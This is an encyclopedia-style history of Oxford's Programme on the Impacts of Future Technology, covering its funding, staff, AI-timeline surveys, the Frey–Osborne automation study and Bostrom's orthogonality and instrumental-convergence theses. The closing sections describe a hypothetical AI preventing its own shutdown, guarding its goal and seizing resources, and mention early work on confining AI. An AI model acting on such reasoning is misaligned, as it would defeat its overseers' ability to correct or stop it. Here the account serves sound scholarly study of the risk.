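# The Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology and its research on AI risk, 2011–2015

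## How the programme was founded, funded and staffed, and how it ended

The Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology, or FutureTech, was a research programme at the University of Oxford that ran from 2011 to 2015. The philosopher Nick Bostrom directed it, and the Oxford Martin School, a body within the university that pays for research across departments on global problems, funded it. Its members studied where technology might lead over the next thirty to fifty years, and much of their work was on artificial intelligence. They asked when machines might match human abilities, why a very capable machine might do harm, and why people competing to build one might take too many risks. Bostrom's bestselling book *Superintelligence* (2014) dates from this period.

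Bostrom also ran the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which he had founded at Oxford in 2005. Its central subject was existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out early, or survives but permanently loses most of its potential. A pandemic that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe, and so would a permanent world dictatorship. A war that killed millions would not be one if civilisation later recovered.

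### Telling the programme apart from FHI

The programme and FHI shared a director, premises and most of their staff. Beckstead (2014), in *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014*, called both of them FHI. Both men knew the arrangement first-hand, Nick Beckstead as a research fellow at FHI and Ó hÉigeartaigh as its manager. Ó hÉigeartaigh's job covered FHI "and its constituent programmes", and FutureTech was one of those, alongside FHI's core research and a project with an insurance company. A post on the forum LessWrong, *New AI risks research institute at Oxford*, described the programme as "roughly a spin-off of FHI". The programme was to focus on AI, nanotechnology and "differential technological development", which means hastening protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones.

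Even the Oxford Martin School has not consistently distinguished the programme from FHI. Its page *The Future of Humanity Institute* says direct funding for FHI ended in 2012, while *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) gives 2015. The later date is correct only if the programme's grant counts as funding for FHI.

A work counts as the programme's if the School listed it among the programme's publications, or if an author gave the programme as an affiliation or thanked it in the acknowledgements. Anything else from those years counts as the work of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). The School's list, in *The Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology*, has thirteen titles, including *Superintelligence* and a paper on famous AI predictions. Seven are works of economics, on patents, brands, the fortunes of cities and new kinds of work. Three titles,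 including *Superintelligence*, also appear on the School's list for FHI. The programme's list omits two of Bostrom's AI papers from 2012, *The Superintelligent Will* and *Thinking Inside the Box* (the second written with two colleagues), though FHI put both on the website it left behind. Papers like these can be credited to the programme only on the basis of an affiliation or an acknowledgement.

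### James Martin's gift and the turn to AI

James Martin was an information-technology entrepreneur who became a futurist and then a philanthropist. According to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Bostrom was a postdoctoral fellow in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy when he learned from another philosopher, Julian Savulescu, that Martin meant to fund research on the future, and he made his case to the university's development office. FHI lore also has Bostrom and Martin sitting side by side at a donors' dinner, but the details are hazy. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million in total, then the largest gift in its history. The gift created the James Martin 21st Century School, later the Oxford Martin School, and a small portion paid for a few people at FHI for three years. In 2009 Martin offered another $50 million if other donors would match it, and according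 to the wiki page *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* they did.

The School's purpose was to start projects that ordinary funders would not. In *Ideas into Action*, a review of its first ten years, Scott and Stewart count 45 teams and £50 million raised and invested. Each team had to work on a problem of global scale and do research that could not have gone ahead without the School. FHI easily met the second condition. Anders Sandberg, who worked at FHI from 2006, recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that academic funders like prestige, a track record and a clear disciplinary home, and that FHI had none of these at the beginning. He warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete.

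From 2006 to 2008, FHI's main project was an EU-funded study of the ethics of human enhancement, which means improving people's abilities with drugs, genetics or other technology. The institute had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they felt obliged to write papers that other academics would recognise as academic. By 2010 they were winding this work down. The public was still interested, but enhancement seemed likely to matter less over the coming years than catastrophic risks and AI. Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew until it became a separate book. The School's second grant arrived during this shift.

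### The grant

According to Sandberg, the School's first round of funding for FHI was £1.3 million, for 2006 to 2012. The second round came through the programme and was £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014, with a further £225,000 from a private donor. Amlin, a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers), paid FHI £0.9 million between 2013 and 2016, and private individuals gave £760,000 before 2016. Sandberg estimates that the School supplied 60% of FHI's money from 2005 to 2016, Amlin 20% and private donors 20%. These shares roughly match the amounts above. If the £225,000 is part of the £760,000, the School gave £2.5 million of a total of about £4.2 million.

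The dates are harder to reconcile. The School gives 2011 to 2015 for the programme, and Ó hÉigeartaigh expected one of FHI's two large grants to run until August 2015. Sandberg's 2012 to 2014 may be the years when the money came in, with some left to spend afterwards, but that is a guess.

The £1.2 million grant came to £300,000 to £400,000 a year if spread over three or four years. FHI's whole budget in the year before April 2014 was about £700,000, which directly paid for nine researchers, two project managers and an administrator, so the programme funded roughly half of the group. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Beckstead that a researcher cost about £55,000 a year with the bare essentials, or £77,000 with travel, workshops and a share of administration. At those rates the grant would fund between four and seven people, and in practice fewer, because it also had to cover a professor's salary.

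### Who worked there, and who paid them

The professor was Bostrom. Ó hÉigeartaigh said in 2014 that one project, due to end in August 2015, paid for both Bostrom's salary and FHI's shared costs, such as visitors, conferences and the website. That project must have been the programme, because Amlin's funding ran into 2016.

Several of the others were paid from other sources. Stuart Armstrong, who worked on predicting AI and on ways to control it, joined FHI in September 2011, the month the programme started. But in November 2012 FHI was paying both Armstrong and Sandberg out of unassigned funds until it could find grants for them, as Ó hÉigeartaigh told John Maxwell, who posted *Room for more funding at the Future of Humanity Institute* on LessWrong. Sandberg, who studied subjects ranging from unlikely disasters to the far future, later became senior researcher on the Amlin project while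 holding the title of James Martin research fellow, according to the speaker profile *Anders Sandberg*. Daniel Dewey came in 2012 to do technical research on AI safety. By 2014 a donor, Alexander Tamas, was funding his salary with a gift that ran until summer 2015, and the byline of Russell, Dewey and Tegmark lists him as the Alexander Tamas Research Fellow on Machine Superintelligence.

Vincent Müller and Carl Frey, who both arrived in 2013, have the closest ties to the programme. Sandberg writes that Müller, a philosopher who organised conferences and surveyed AI experts, joined because of it. Frey, an economist, and Michael Osborne of Oxford's engineering department wrote a study of which jobs computers might take, and the School puts that study first in its account of the programme's research. Eric Drexler, the engineer who made nanotechnology famous, had joined FHI in 2011. The School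 lists his book under the programme, which suggests, but does not prove, that part of the grant supported him.

One of Ó hÉigeartaigh's main aims as academic manager was to take over meetings and management from Bostrom so that Bostrom could write. What staff could work on depended partly on who funded their salaries. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Beckstead that Bostrom and Dewey could give almost all their time to what they thought most important, while the rest worked under "fairly substantial constraints" from funders.

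In spring 2012 the programme advertised a James Martin fellowship for one year full-time, or two years part-time, at £29,249 to £39,257 a year. The fellow would study the social, economic and strategic effects of disruptive technologies, for example in machine intelligence, biosecurity and surveillance. Applicants could come from any discipline. The programme suggested economics, political science, law and sociology, with game theory and risk management as useful extras, but did not list computer science. For one post in about late 2012, FHI had four applicants it wanted but could pay for only one.

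### The conferences

FHI had just seven full-time researchers in November 2012, its largest team up to then, so it relied on meetings to draw other people into the subject. The first, the Winter Intelligence Conference of 14 to 17 January 2011, took place before the programme existed. Demis Hassabis gave a talk on behalf of DeepMind, then a new company, and an early manuscript of *Superintelligence* circulated among the guests. Sandberg calls it FHI's first conference explicitly about AI, but the Future of Humanity Institute's *Winter Intelligence Conference 2011* describes a long weekend on philosophy, cognitive science and machine intelligence, with questions such as what holds our experiences together. On the third day the hosts took an informal poll about machine intelligence, which Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) wrote up in *Machine Intelligence Survey*.

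In December 2012 Oxford hosted AGI-12, that year's conference for researchers working towards artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human mental abilities. FHI added its own conference, AGI-Impacts, on 10 and 11 December to discuss the effects and dangers of such a machine, and people attending AGI-12 could stay for it.

The Philosophy and Theory of AI conference followed in September 2013, also in Oxford. The philosopher Daniel Dennett took part, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the keynote. Seven months later, Ó hÉigeartaigh attributed Russell's active involvement to FHI's efforts to raise awareness of AI risk. He was talking to a colleague about FHI's need for money, so he may have overstated its influence, but Russell did go on to write with Dewey.

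### Allies in California and Cambridge

The Singularity Institute, a Californian non-profit that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, worked on the same problem from outside the universities. Its best-known thinker, Eliezer Yudkowsky, spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophes and wrote for Overcoming Bias, the FHI-supported blog from which LessWrong grew. People from the institute visiting Oxford joined the discussions behind Armstrong's paper on keeping an AI confined, as a commenter pointed out under *New AI risks research institute at Oxford*. FHI hosted a week-long mathematics workshop led by MIRI in November 2013 and another workshop with MIRI in July 2014. The ties were mostly between individuals; an FHI researcher, evidently Armstrong, wrote in the comments on Maxwell's post that FHI tended to deal with particular people rather than organisations.

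The link with Cambridge was closer, because the two places shared a manager. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) there in 2012, and Ó hÉigeartaigh became its first executive director while still working for FHI. Notes published by Open Philanthropy (2013) describe CSER as still in development, with a board and one employee. By April 2014 it had £60,000 of seed money from Tallinn, partly spent, and another £24,000 so that Ó hÉigeartaigh could spend four days a week in Cambridge. The European Research Council had narrowly rejected a large funding proposal. CSER's founders were advising policymakers and giving lectures, but its research programmes had not begun.

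### Work on other subjects

AI was never the programme's only subject. In *Radical Abundance* (2013) Drexler set out a strategy for atomically precise manufacturing, which is building things by placing atoms and molecules exactly where a design requires them. Sandberg wrote on the feasibility and ethics of brain emulation, the copying of a brain's working structure into software. Carl Shulman and Bostrom asked how much parents could raise their children's intelligence by choosing among embryos. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated how a civilisation might spread between galaxies, and concluded that the absence of visible aliens is a harder puzzle than earlier analyses had suggested. Of these works, only Drexler's book is on the School's list for the programme. FHI took on the Amlin project partly to keep its staff. Insurers rely on the same few imperfect models of catastrophes, and Amlin wanted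 to know whether this could make many of them fail together, much as shared errors had hurt the banks in 2007 and 2008. The work ended in 2015 with a scoring system for such risk. Sandberg thought the work useful but "not a natural fit", and FHI passed the research on to another Oxford institute.

### The end of the grant, and of FHI

In April 2014, sixteen months before the grant ran out, FHI had found no replacement for it and had about £100,000 in reserve. New funding came soon after *Superintelligence* appeared that summer. Elon Musk, who had recommended the book, gave $10 million for research on AI risk. His donation and a contribution from the Open Philanthropy Project funded a £1 million grant to FHI and CSER for a joint centre, as the Oxford Martin School announced in *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015). The grant was the largest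 in a round that drew nearly 300 applications. The European Research Council gave Bostrom €2 million in the same year.

The School continued the research on jobs through a Programme on Technology and Employment, which it started in 2015 under Frey and Osborne and which later became its Programme on the Future of Work. In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust granted £10 million for a Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, with Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley as partners, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015). The grant was more than eight times what the School had spent on FutureTech. The University of Cambridge has since brought the Leverhulme centre and CSER together in an Institute for Technology and Humanity.

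FHI continued for almost nine years after the programme ended and grew to about 40 staff. In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it, froze FHI's hiring and fundraising. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. In its farewell statement, FHI blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" from the faculty. It once took 308 emails to get a small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it, and staff jokingly made that number a unit called the "Oxford".

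The university told Ough only that it regularly reviews how it organises research and had decided to close FHI after such a review. Bostrom reports a more specific reason, that Oxford lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute. He also asked whether a racist email he wrote in 1996 had played any part, and was told it had not. He had published the email with an apology in January 2023, when a critic was about to publish it, and the university had suspended and then cleared him. The wiki *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* connects the closure with that affair, but the freeze began more than two years before the email came to light.

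FHI's complaint about bureaucracy is probably true but incomplete. The Global Priorities Institute, a comparable group, managed under the same faculty, and some of FHI's own people put part of the blame on FHI itself. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote afterwards that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its scheme for young researchers, told Bostrom in a 2021 resignation letter that he had put his own research ahead of relations with the university, and that the institute had suffered for it. Bostrom told Ough that he regretted not shutting FHI down himself in 2019 or 2020.

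## Predicting when AI would arrive and which jobs it would take

How urgently people should prepare for powerful AI depends partly on how soon it will arrive. In 2012 and 2013, researchers in and around the programme reviewed sixty years of predictions about AI, polled people who worked on it, and estimated which jobs computers could soon do. Critics found fault with all three studies, and in one case the authors agreed they had made a mistake.

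### Sixty years of predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) asked whether experts' predicted dates for AI deserve any trust. Kaj Sotala worked at the Singularity Institute, where Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950 from the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for a machine with roughly human mental abilities. The paper acknowledges the School's help.

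Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range and the median expert's answer from a collection of expert opinions. If someone gave a year by which AI had a 50% chance of arriving, he used that year. Some people had predicted a machine a little below human level or far above it. He did not adjust their dates, because about as many of these predictions were below human level as above it.

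The two authors had reasons to expect poor results before they looked at the data. Psychologists who study expertise have found that experts judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. A weather forecaster gets this feedback daily. Someone who predicts human-level AI does it a few times in a career, about a machine nobody has seen, and may have retired before anyone can check. Accuracy also depends on the kind of obstacle that remains. People can estimate how long a known amount of work will take, which is why video games tend to come out roughly when their makers expect, but they cannot estimate when someone will have a new idea. The paper's example of an insight nobody can date was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the prime numbers.

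The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between experts were common. Many predictions still put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, including 21 of the 62 that Armstrong and Sotala counted as expert (34%) and 13 of the 33 they counted as non-expert (39%). A cynical explanation is that twenty years is close enough to make the forecaster's work seem important but far enough off that nobody will prove the prediction wrong in time. The data gave little support to another popular theory, that people expect AI just in time to save them from dying. Of 55 predictions by people whose life expectancy Armstrong and Sotala could estimate, only 12 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The 15 predictions that had already failed looked much like the rest. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert forecasts were no different from amateur ones or from past failures.

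The comparison of experts with amateurs was wrong. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, noticed that the published spreadsheet did not record who was an expert. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the mistake to a column headed "expert authority", which had 62 entries. It recorded how someone had reached a prediction, in this case by relying on expert intuition and not on a model or an argument. An AI researcher who gave reasons therefore counted as a non-expert, and an outsider who relied on experts counted as an expert. The roboticist Rodney Brooks and the inventor Ray Kurzweil were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by who had made them:

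| Who made the prediction | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

So the groups do differ a lot. AGI researchers may know something the others don't, or they may have entered the field because they were already optimists, and the figures fit either explanation. The bunching is weaker than it first appeared. Armstrong still saw it in every group except "others", but it is slight among ordinary AI researchers, and he called the data "incredibly sparse". The wide spread of dates and the result about life expectancy still hold, because neither depends on the faulty column. The similarity to failed predictions was always weak evidence, because there were only 15 of them and long-range forecasts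 had little chance of being included. A forecast made in 1990, for example, could fail by 2012 only if it predicted AI in less than 22 years.

For decades, "twenty years away" had been a bad prediction of when AI would arrive, but it may turn out to have been a good one in 2012. A prediction that year of 16 to 25 years would put AI's arrival between 2028 and 2037, which many current forecasters would consider reasonable or even late.

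### The survey of experts

Vincent Müller and Bostrom surveyed researchers about when AI would arrive and reported the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). Their questionnaire included the programme's web address, and they told invitees that Bostrom would use the answers in *Superintelligence*. They avoided terms such as "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence", which might have put some people off, and asked instead about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as a machine "that can carry out most human professions at least as well as ...". Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, assuming that nothing seriously disrupted science.

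The invitations went to 549 people in four groups, and 170 replied. The last column below is the sum of the average probabilities that respondents gave to a "bad" and an "extremely bad" long-run effect on humanity.

| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI | Bad or extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 35% |
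| Participants in the two AGI conferences at Oxford in 2012 | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 36% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2050 | 19% |
| The 100 most-cited AI researchers | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 21% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 31% |

Across all respondents, the median year was 2022 for a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2075 for a 90% chance. The 2075 median would be later if it included the 28 people who ticked "never". The median respondent gave a 75% chance that machines would greatly surpass people in most professions within thirty years of HLMI, but only a 10% chance that they would within two.

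The AGI conferences supplied 42% of the replies, and their participants had more reason than most to think AGI was feasible. Their median was 2040, the same as the overall median, while the medians of the other three groups were eight to ten years later. Müller and Bostrom's summary gives "2040-2050", which describes the four groups better. The 31% figure also combines groups with different views. The most-cited researchers gave an average probability of 8% to an "extremely bad" outcome, which the questionnaire equated with existential catastrophe, and the AGI group gave it 24%.

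People who thought the subject silly may not have answered the questionnaire. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s and a keynote speaker at the 2011 conference, refused and let Müller and Bostrom print his reasons. He called the questionnaire "biased" and "a waste of time". To check what non-respondents thought, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them at random and pressed them by personal email. Three answered. The two from the most-cited group expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than their group's median, and the one from the philosophy conference expected it later. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected later dates, but they admitted that the sample was tiny, and three replies show almost nothing either way.

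Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, objected to Bostrom's reliance on such surveys and did his own. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, he had a one-question survey sent to 193 fellows of the main professional association for AI, asking when we would achieve superintelligence as Bostrom defined it. Of the 80 who replied, none expected it within ten years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% said never.

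Most of these answers are consistent with Bostrom's view, although Etzioni thought they refuted it. The most-cited researchers in the earlier survey saw an even chance of HLMI by 2050 and an even chance of superintelligence within thirty years of HLMI. Anyone who still held those views in 2016 would have ticked "more than 25 years". Stuart Russell did, and he and Allan Dafoe then defended Bostrom in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. The quarter who said "never" are better evidence for Etzioni's view, since only 4% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents thought that HLMI would never reach even a 50% chance. The two questions differ, but the first survey seems to have missed some sceptics.

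### Later surveys and the forecasts of 2026

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the largest survey since then. In October 2023 they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and they published the full results two years later. They defined HLMI more strictly, as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave this a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, compared with a 50% chance by 2060 in the forecast a year earlier.

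The answers depended heavily on how the questions were worded. Respondents who were asked for the year by which HLMI would have a given chance of arriving, as in Müller and Bostrom's survey, put a 50% chance 17 years from 2023, in 2040. Those who were asked for the chance of HLMI by a given year put it 34 years away. The earlier survey had also given 2040, but for a less demanding definition of HLMI. When Grace and her colleagues asked about the automation of all occupations instead of all tasks, the 50% date was 2116. The two events are nearly the same, so a gap of about seventy years suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

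Forecasts also still depend on who is asked. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group of forecasters comparable to the AGI conference attendees. Many were fairly new to AI, and half of the group expected HLMI in this strict sense by 2030.

As of spring 2026, a standing panel of experts still expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) to be decades away. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defined AGI as a system that beats nearly all professionals at non-physical work for no more than five times the cost. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median forecast for the year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events.

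The same panel also made a shorter-term forecast, using a measure from the research organisation METR. METR rates AI systems by the length of the software tasks they can complete, counted in the hours a human expert would need. The experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best system would complete tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% success. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported a system that scored nearly as high, at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

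Benjamin Todd, who had himself forecast in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, found the same pattern more widely. His *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. These results are a reason to suspect that the panel's date of 2050 is too late, though errors in short-term forecasts don't necessarily carry over to forecasts 25 years ahead.

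Forecasts from November 2026 put the arrival of advanced AI much sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" during 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. They define this as, roughly, the point at which a company would rather keep its automated researchers than employ the best human researchers without AI. Previously, the earliest forecast among them gave a 50% chance by the end of 2028. They changed their minds after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate, mostly because of AI. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, so the new date is based on a very uncertain estimate, and the group warned that its hurried modelling might contain errors. Müller and Bostrom's HLMI is also a broader milestone, since it includes the work of plumbers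 and nurses. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that some experts think superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as the following year.

Worry about the outcome persisted as the samples grew. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. In a survey described in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems.

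Müller and Bostrom had also asked which research approaches would contribute most to HLMI. Cognitive science came first, chosen by 48% of respondents. Neural networks, the basis of today's leading systems, ranked lower at 40%, followed by faster hardware at 37% and large datasets at 36%. 18% said that no method would ever contribute.

### Which jobs computers could do

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Frey and Osborne examined which existing jobs computers could take over, leaving general intelligence aside. The programme and Oxford's engineering department hosted the "Machines and Employment" workshop for the study. The paper lists the second author as Michael Osborne, but the Oxford Martin School now gives the name as Maike Osborne.

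Drawing on the workshop, Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations by hand, choosing only ones they felt sure about. An occupation got a 1 if state-of-the-art equipment, given enough data, could do all of its tasks, and a 0 otherwise. Frey and Osborne then took nine ratings for each occupation from O\*NET, a US government database of what jobs require. The ratings, which include finger dexterity, originality and persuasion, cover what they saw as the three main obstacles to automation: handling objects in awkward surroundings, creativity, and social skill.

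A classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, then extended the labels to 702 occupations. It works out a score *f* from an occupation's nine ratings and turns the score into a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a score of 2 gives 88%, and −2 gives 12%. The classifier estimates the scores from the 70 labelled occupations, on the assumption that occupations with similar ratings should have similar scores. If an occupation resembles none of the 70, its probability stays near 50%. The method, a Gaussian process, allows for curved relationships, so dexterity might matter a lot at one level and hardly at all at another.

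To test the classifier, Frey and Osborne trained it on half of the labels and had it predict the other half, repeating this a hundred times with different halves. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.89, compared with 0.83 for a simpler linear model. The labels therefore followed a consistent pattern in the ratings, but they could still have been wrong, because a group of experts can be consistently mistaken.

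Occupations with a probability of automation above 70% accounted for 47% of US employment in 2010, or about 65 million jobs. Another 19% was in the middle range, and 33% was in occupations below 30%. The high group included most transport, office-support and factory work, along with many service jobs. Managers, teachers, doctors, artists and scientists were mostly in the low group, and better-paid and better-educated workers generally looked safer.

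Frey and Osborne's 47% refers to jobs that could be automated "perhaps over the next decade or two". They wrote that they were not attempting to estimate how many actually would be, so the figure is not a forecast of unemployment. They left out wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance, and they did not count new jobs. Employment statistics therefore cannot show whether the figure was right. If people are still driving lorries in 2033, the technology may have fallen short, or drivers may be cheaper than the machines. Frey and Osborne also noted that nobody can judge whether an occupation is automatable until someone has automated it.

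The best-known objection is to estimating risk by occupation. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) pointed out that high-risk occupations often include tasks that machines do badly, and that people with the same job title do different tasks. They instead looked at the tasks of individual workers in 21 countries and found that 9% of jobs were automatable on average, from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria.

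In a 2023 reappraisal, *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, Frey and Osborne answered that counting tasks misses how automation happens. Lamplighters lost their jobs even though no machine ever did most of their tasks, such as climbing lampposts with a torch. Electric lamps came in, at first with a switch on each one, and later substations controlled whole streets. This is a good objection to the 9% figure, but it also applies to the 47% figure, because the nine ratings describe the skills people use in a job as it is now and can't account for a redesign that makes those skills irrelevant.

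In the reappraisal, they also conceded that AI had advanced further than they expected. In 2013 they had thought social and creative work fairly safe. Ten years later, chatbots could handle many on-screen conversations and write passable scripts by recombining old ones. The model had rated software engineers as low-risk, but the text of the 2013 paper, which said that their work "may soon largely be computerisable", proved more accurate. They still expected people to keep work that depended on meeting face to face, on truly original ideas, or on acting in the physical world where mistakes can be fatal.

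Frey and Osborne expected AI to increase competition between workers in the near future rather than cause mass unemployment. Early experiments supported this. Programmers with an AI assistant finished a task 56% faster, customer-service agents became 14% more productive, and beginners gained most in both cases. Frey and Osborne compared AI's effect with that of Uber, which let people without a taxi driver's knowledge of the streets compete for fares and cut drivers' hourly earnings by about 10% in the cities it entered.

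All this assumed that AI progress would soon slow. In 2023, Frey and Osborne thought language models might already be near their upper limit, because developers were running short of data and training cost so much. Three years later, Todd found that all the main methods behind recent progress, including training on more data and letting models reason for longer, were still working.

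## Why a capable AI might have harmful goals, and early attempts to control it

In 2012, Bostrom argued that a machine clever enough to threaten people would not necessarily be wise enough not to. Armstrong defended this argument and also looked for ways to keep such a machine under control. In this work, a machine's "goal" is whatever its choices tend to bring about, whether or not the machine has feelings.

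### Clever machines with strange goals

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, put forward two theses. One, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. A machine could be far more intelligent than any human and still have no final goal except to count the grains of sand on a beach.

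Bostrom's thesis depends on defining "intelligence" narrowly, as skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. That skill can serve any end. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. That may be irrational, but he could still be brilliant at planning. Similarly, even if there are moral truths that would move anyone who fully understood them, a machine might plan superbly but lack the abilities needed to understand them.

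Bostrom allowed a few exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent machine that urgently wanted to be unintelligent would not stay intelligent for long. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong (2013) wrote that the thesis "taken literally, is false" and defended a narrower version that excludes goals about the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex for the agent to use.

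He began with ideal agents that exist only in mathematics and maximise any reward they are given. They would need impossible amounts of computing power, but such an agent could design a smaller, physically possible machine to serve the same goal. Armstrong then turned to human-level AI. Human goals range from those of saints to those of serial killers, and if people can build human-level AI, they can probably give it any goal that some human has had and use rewards to push that goal further.

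His best argument about superintelligent machines concerns an "oracle", a machine that does nothing but answer questions accurately. Anyone who had one could connect it to a human-level AI with any goal. That AI would use the oracle to predict the result of each option and pick the one that best served its goal, so the pair would amount to a superintelligence with that goal. Someone who denies the thesis therefore has to believe that nobody could build an oracle.

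Armstrong admitted that his arguments make the orthogonality thesis more likely for machines people could build but don't prove it. The thesis also doesn't show that bad goals are likely in practice. Designers will aim at particular goals with particular methods, and Armstrong wrote that the thesis mainly warns them that intelligence alone won't produce good goals. Bostrom also thought that a simple goal, such as counting, would be easier to build into a machine than human values, but this is an engineering claim that the orthogonality thesis doesn't support.

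### Five means to almost any end

Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue some of the same means. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had made a similar argument in 2008, calling these tendencies "drives". Bostrom avoided that word, noting that people have no drive to file tax returns even though doing so helps them achieve many different goals.

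Bostrom named five such means: self-preservation, keeping one's goals, better cognition, better technology and more resources. A machine whose only final goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as it can would have a reason to pursue all five. It would try to prevent anyone from switching it off, even if it didn't value its own existence, because it could then calculate no more digits. It would also protect its goal, because a machine reprogrammed to forecast the weather won't calculate pi. Bostrom thought that keeping the goal matters more than survival for software, since a program can copy itself and lose little when one copy stops. Better cognition would help the machine find faster methods, and better technology would give it faster chips. Chips need materials and energy, and because the digits of pi never end, the machine could always use more of both.

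There are exceptions here as well. An agent might change its own goal so that others could trust it to keep a bargain, and it has no reason to learn things that don't help it. If resources are hard to get, or rivals of similar power have already taken them, it may do better with what it has. Bostrom was most worried about a superintelligence with no serious rivals. By launching one self-copying space probe, it could gain the resources of much of the observable universe. Humans might try to stop it, and their bodies and planet are also resources it could use.

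A modest goal would not necessarily make the machine safe. An agent whose goal was to make 32 paperclips could make them, then keep acquiring resources to check that there really were 32. Bostrom added that it would keep checking only if doing so had no downside that mattered to the agent and it had nothing better to do. An agent that gave even slight weight to saving energy would soon stop. Convergence therefore gives an agent a reason to acquire more resources, but other reasons may outweigh it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI with states, which seek power but don't always obliterate rival states, perhaps because they care at least a little about the people living in them.

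### Objections and recent evidence

Vincent Müller, who had come to Oxford because of the programme, later criticised this argument. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argued that it uses "intelligence" in two senses. In the claim that a superintelligence would escape human control, the word means general intelligence, like that of humans but greater, while in the orthogonality thesis it means only skill at reaching a given goal. They compare a foot soldier, who finds ways to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war.

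Existing Go programs have the soldier's kind of intelligence. They play at a superhuman level but are harmless outside the game. To become dangerous, such a program would have to consider more than the game itself and work out, for example, that it could win by bribing its opponent, or that it cannot win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine capable of that would not also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

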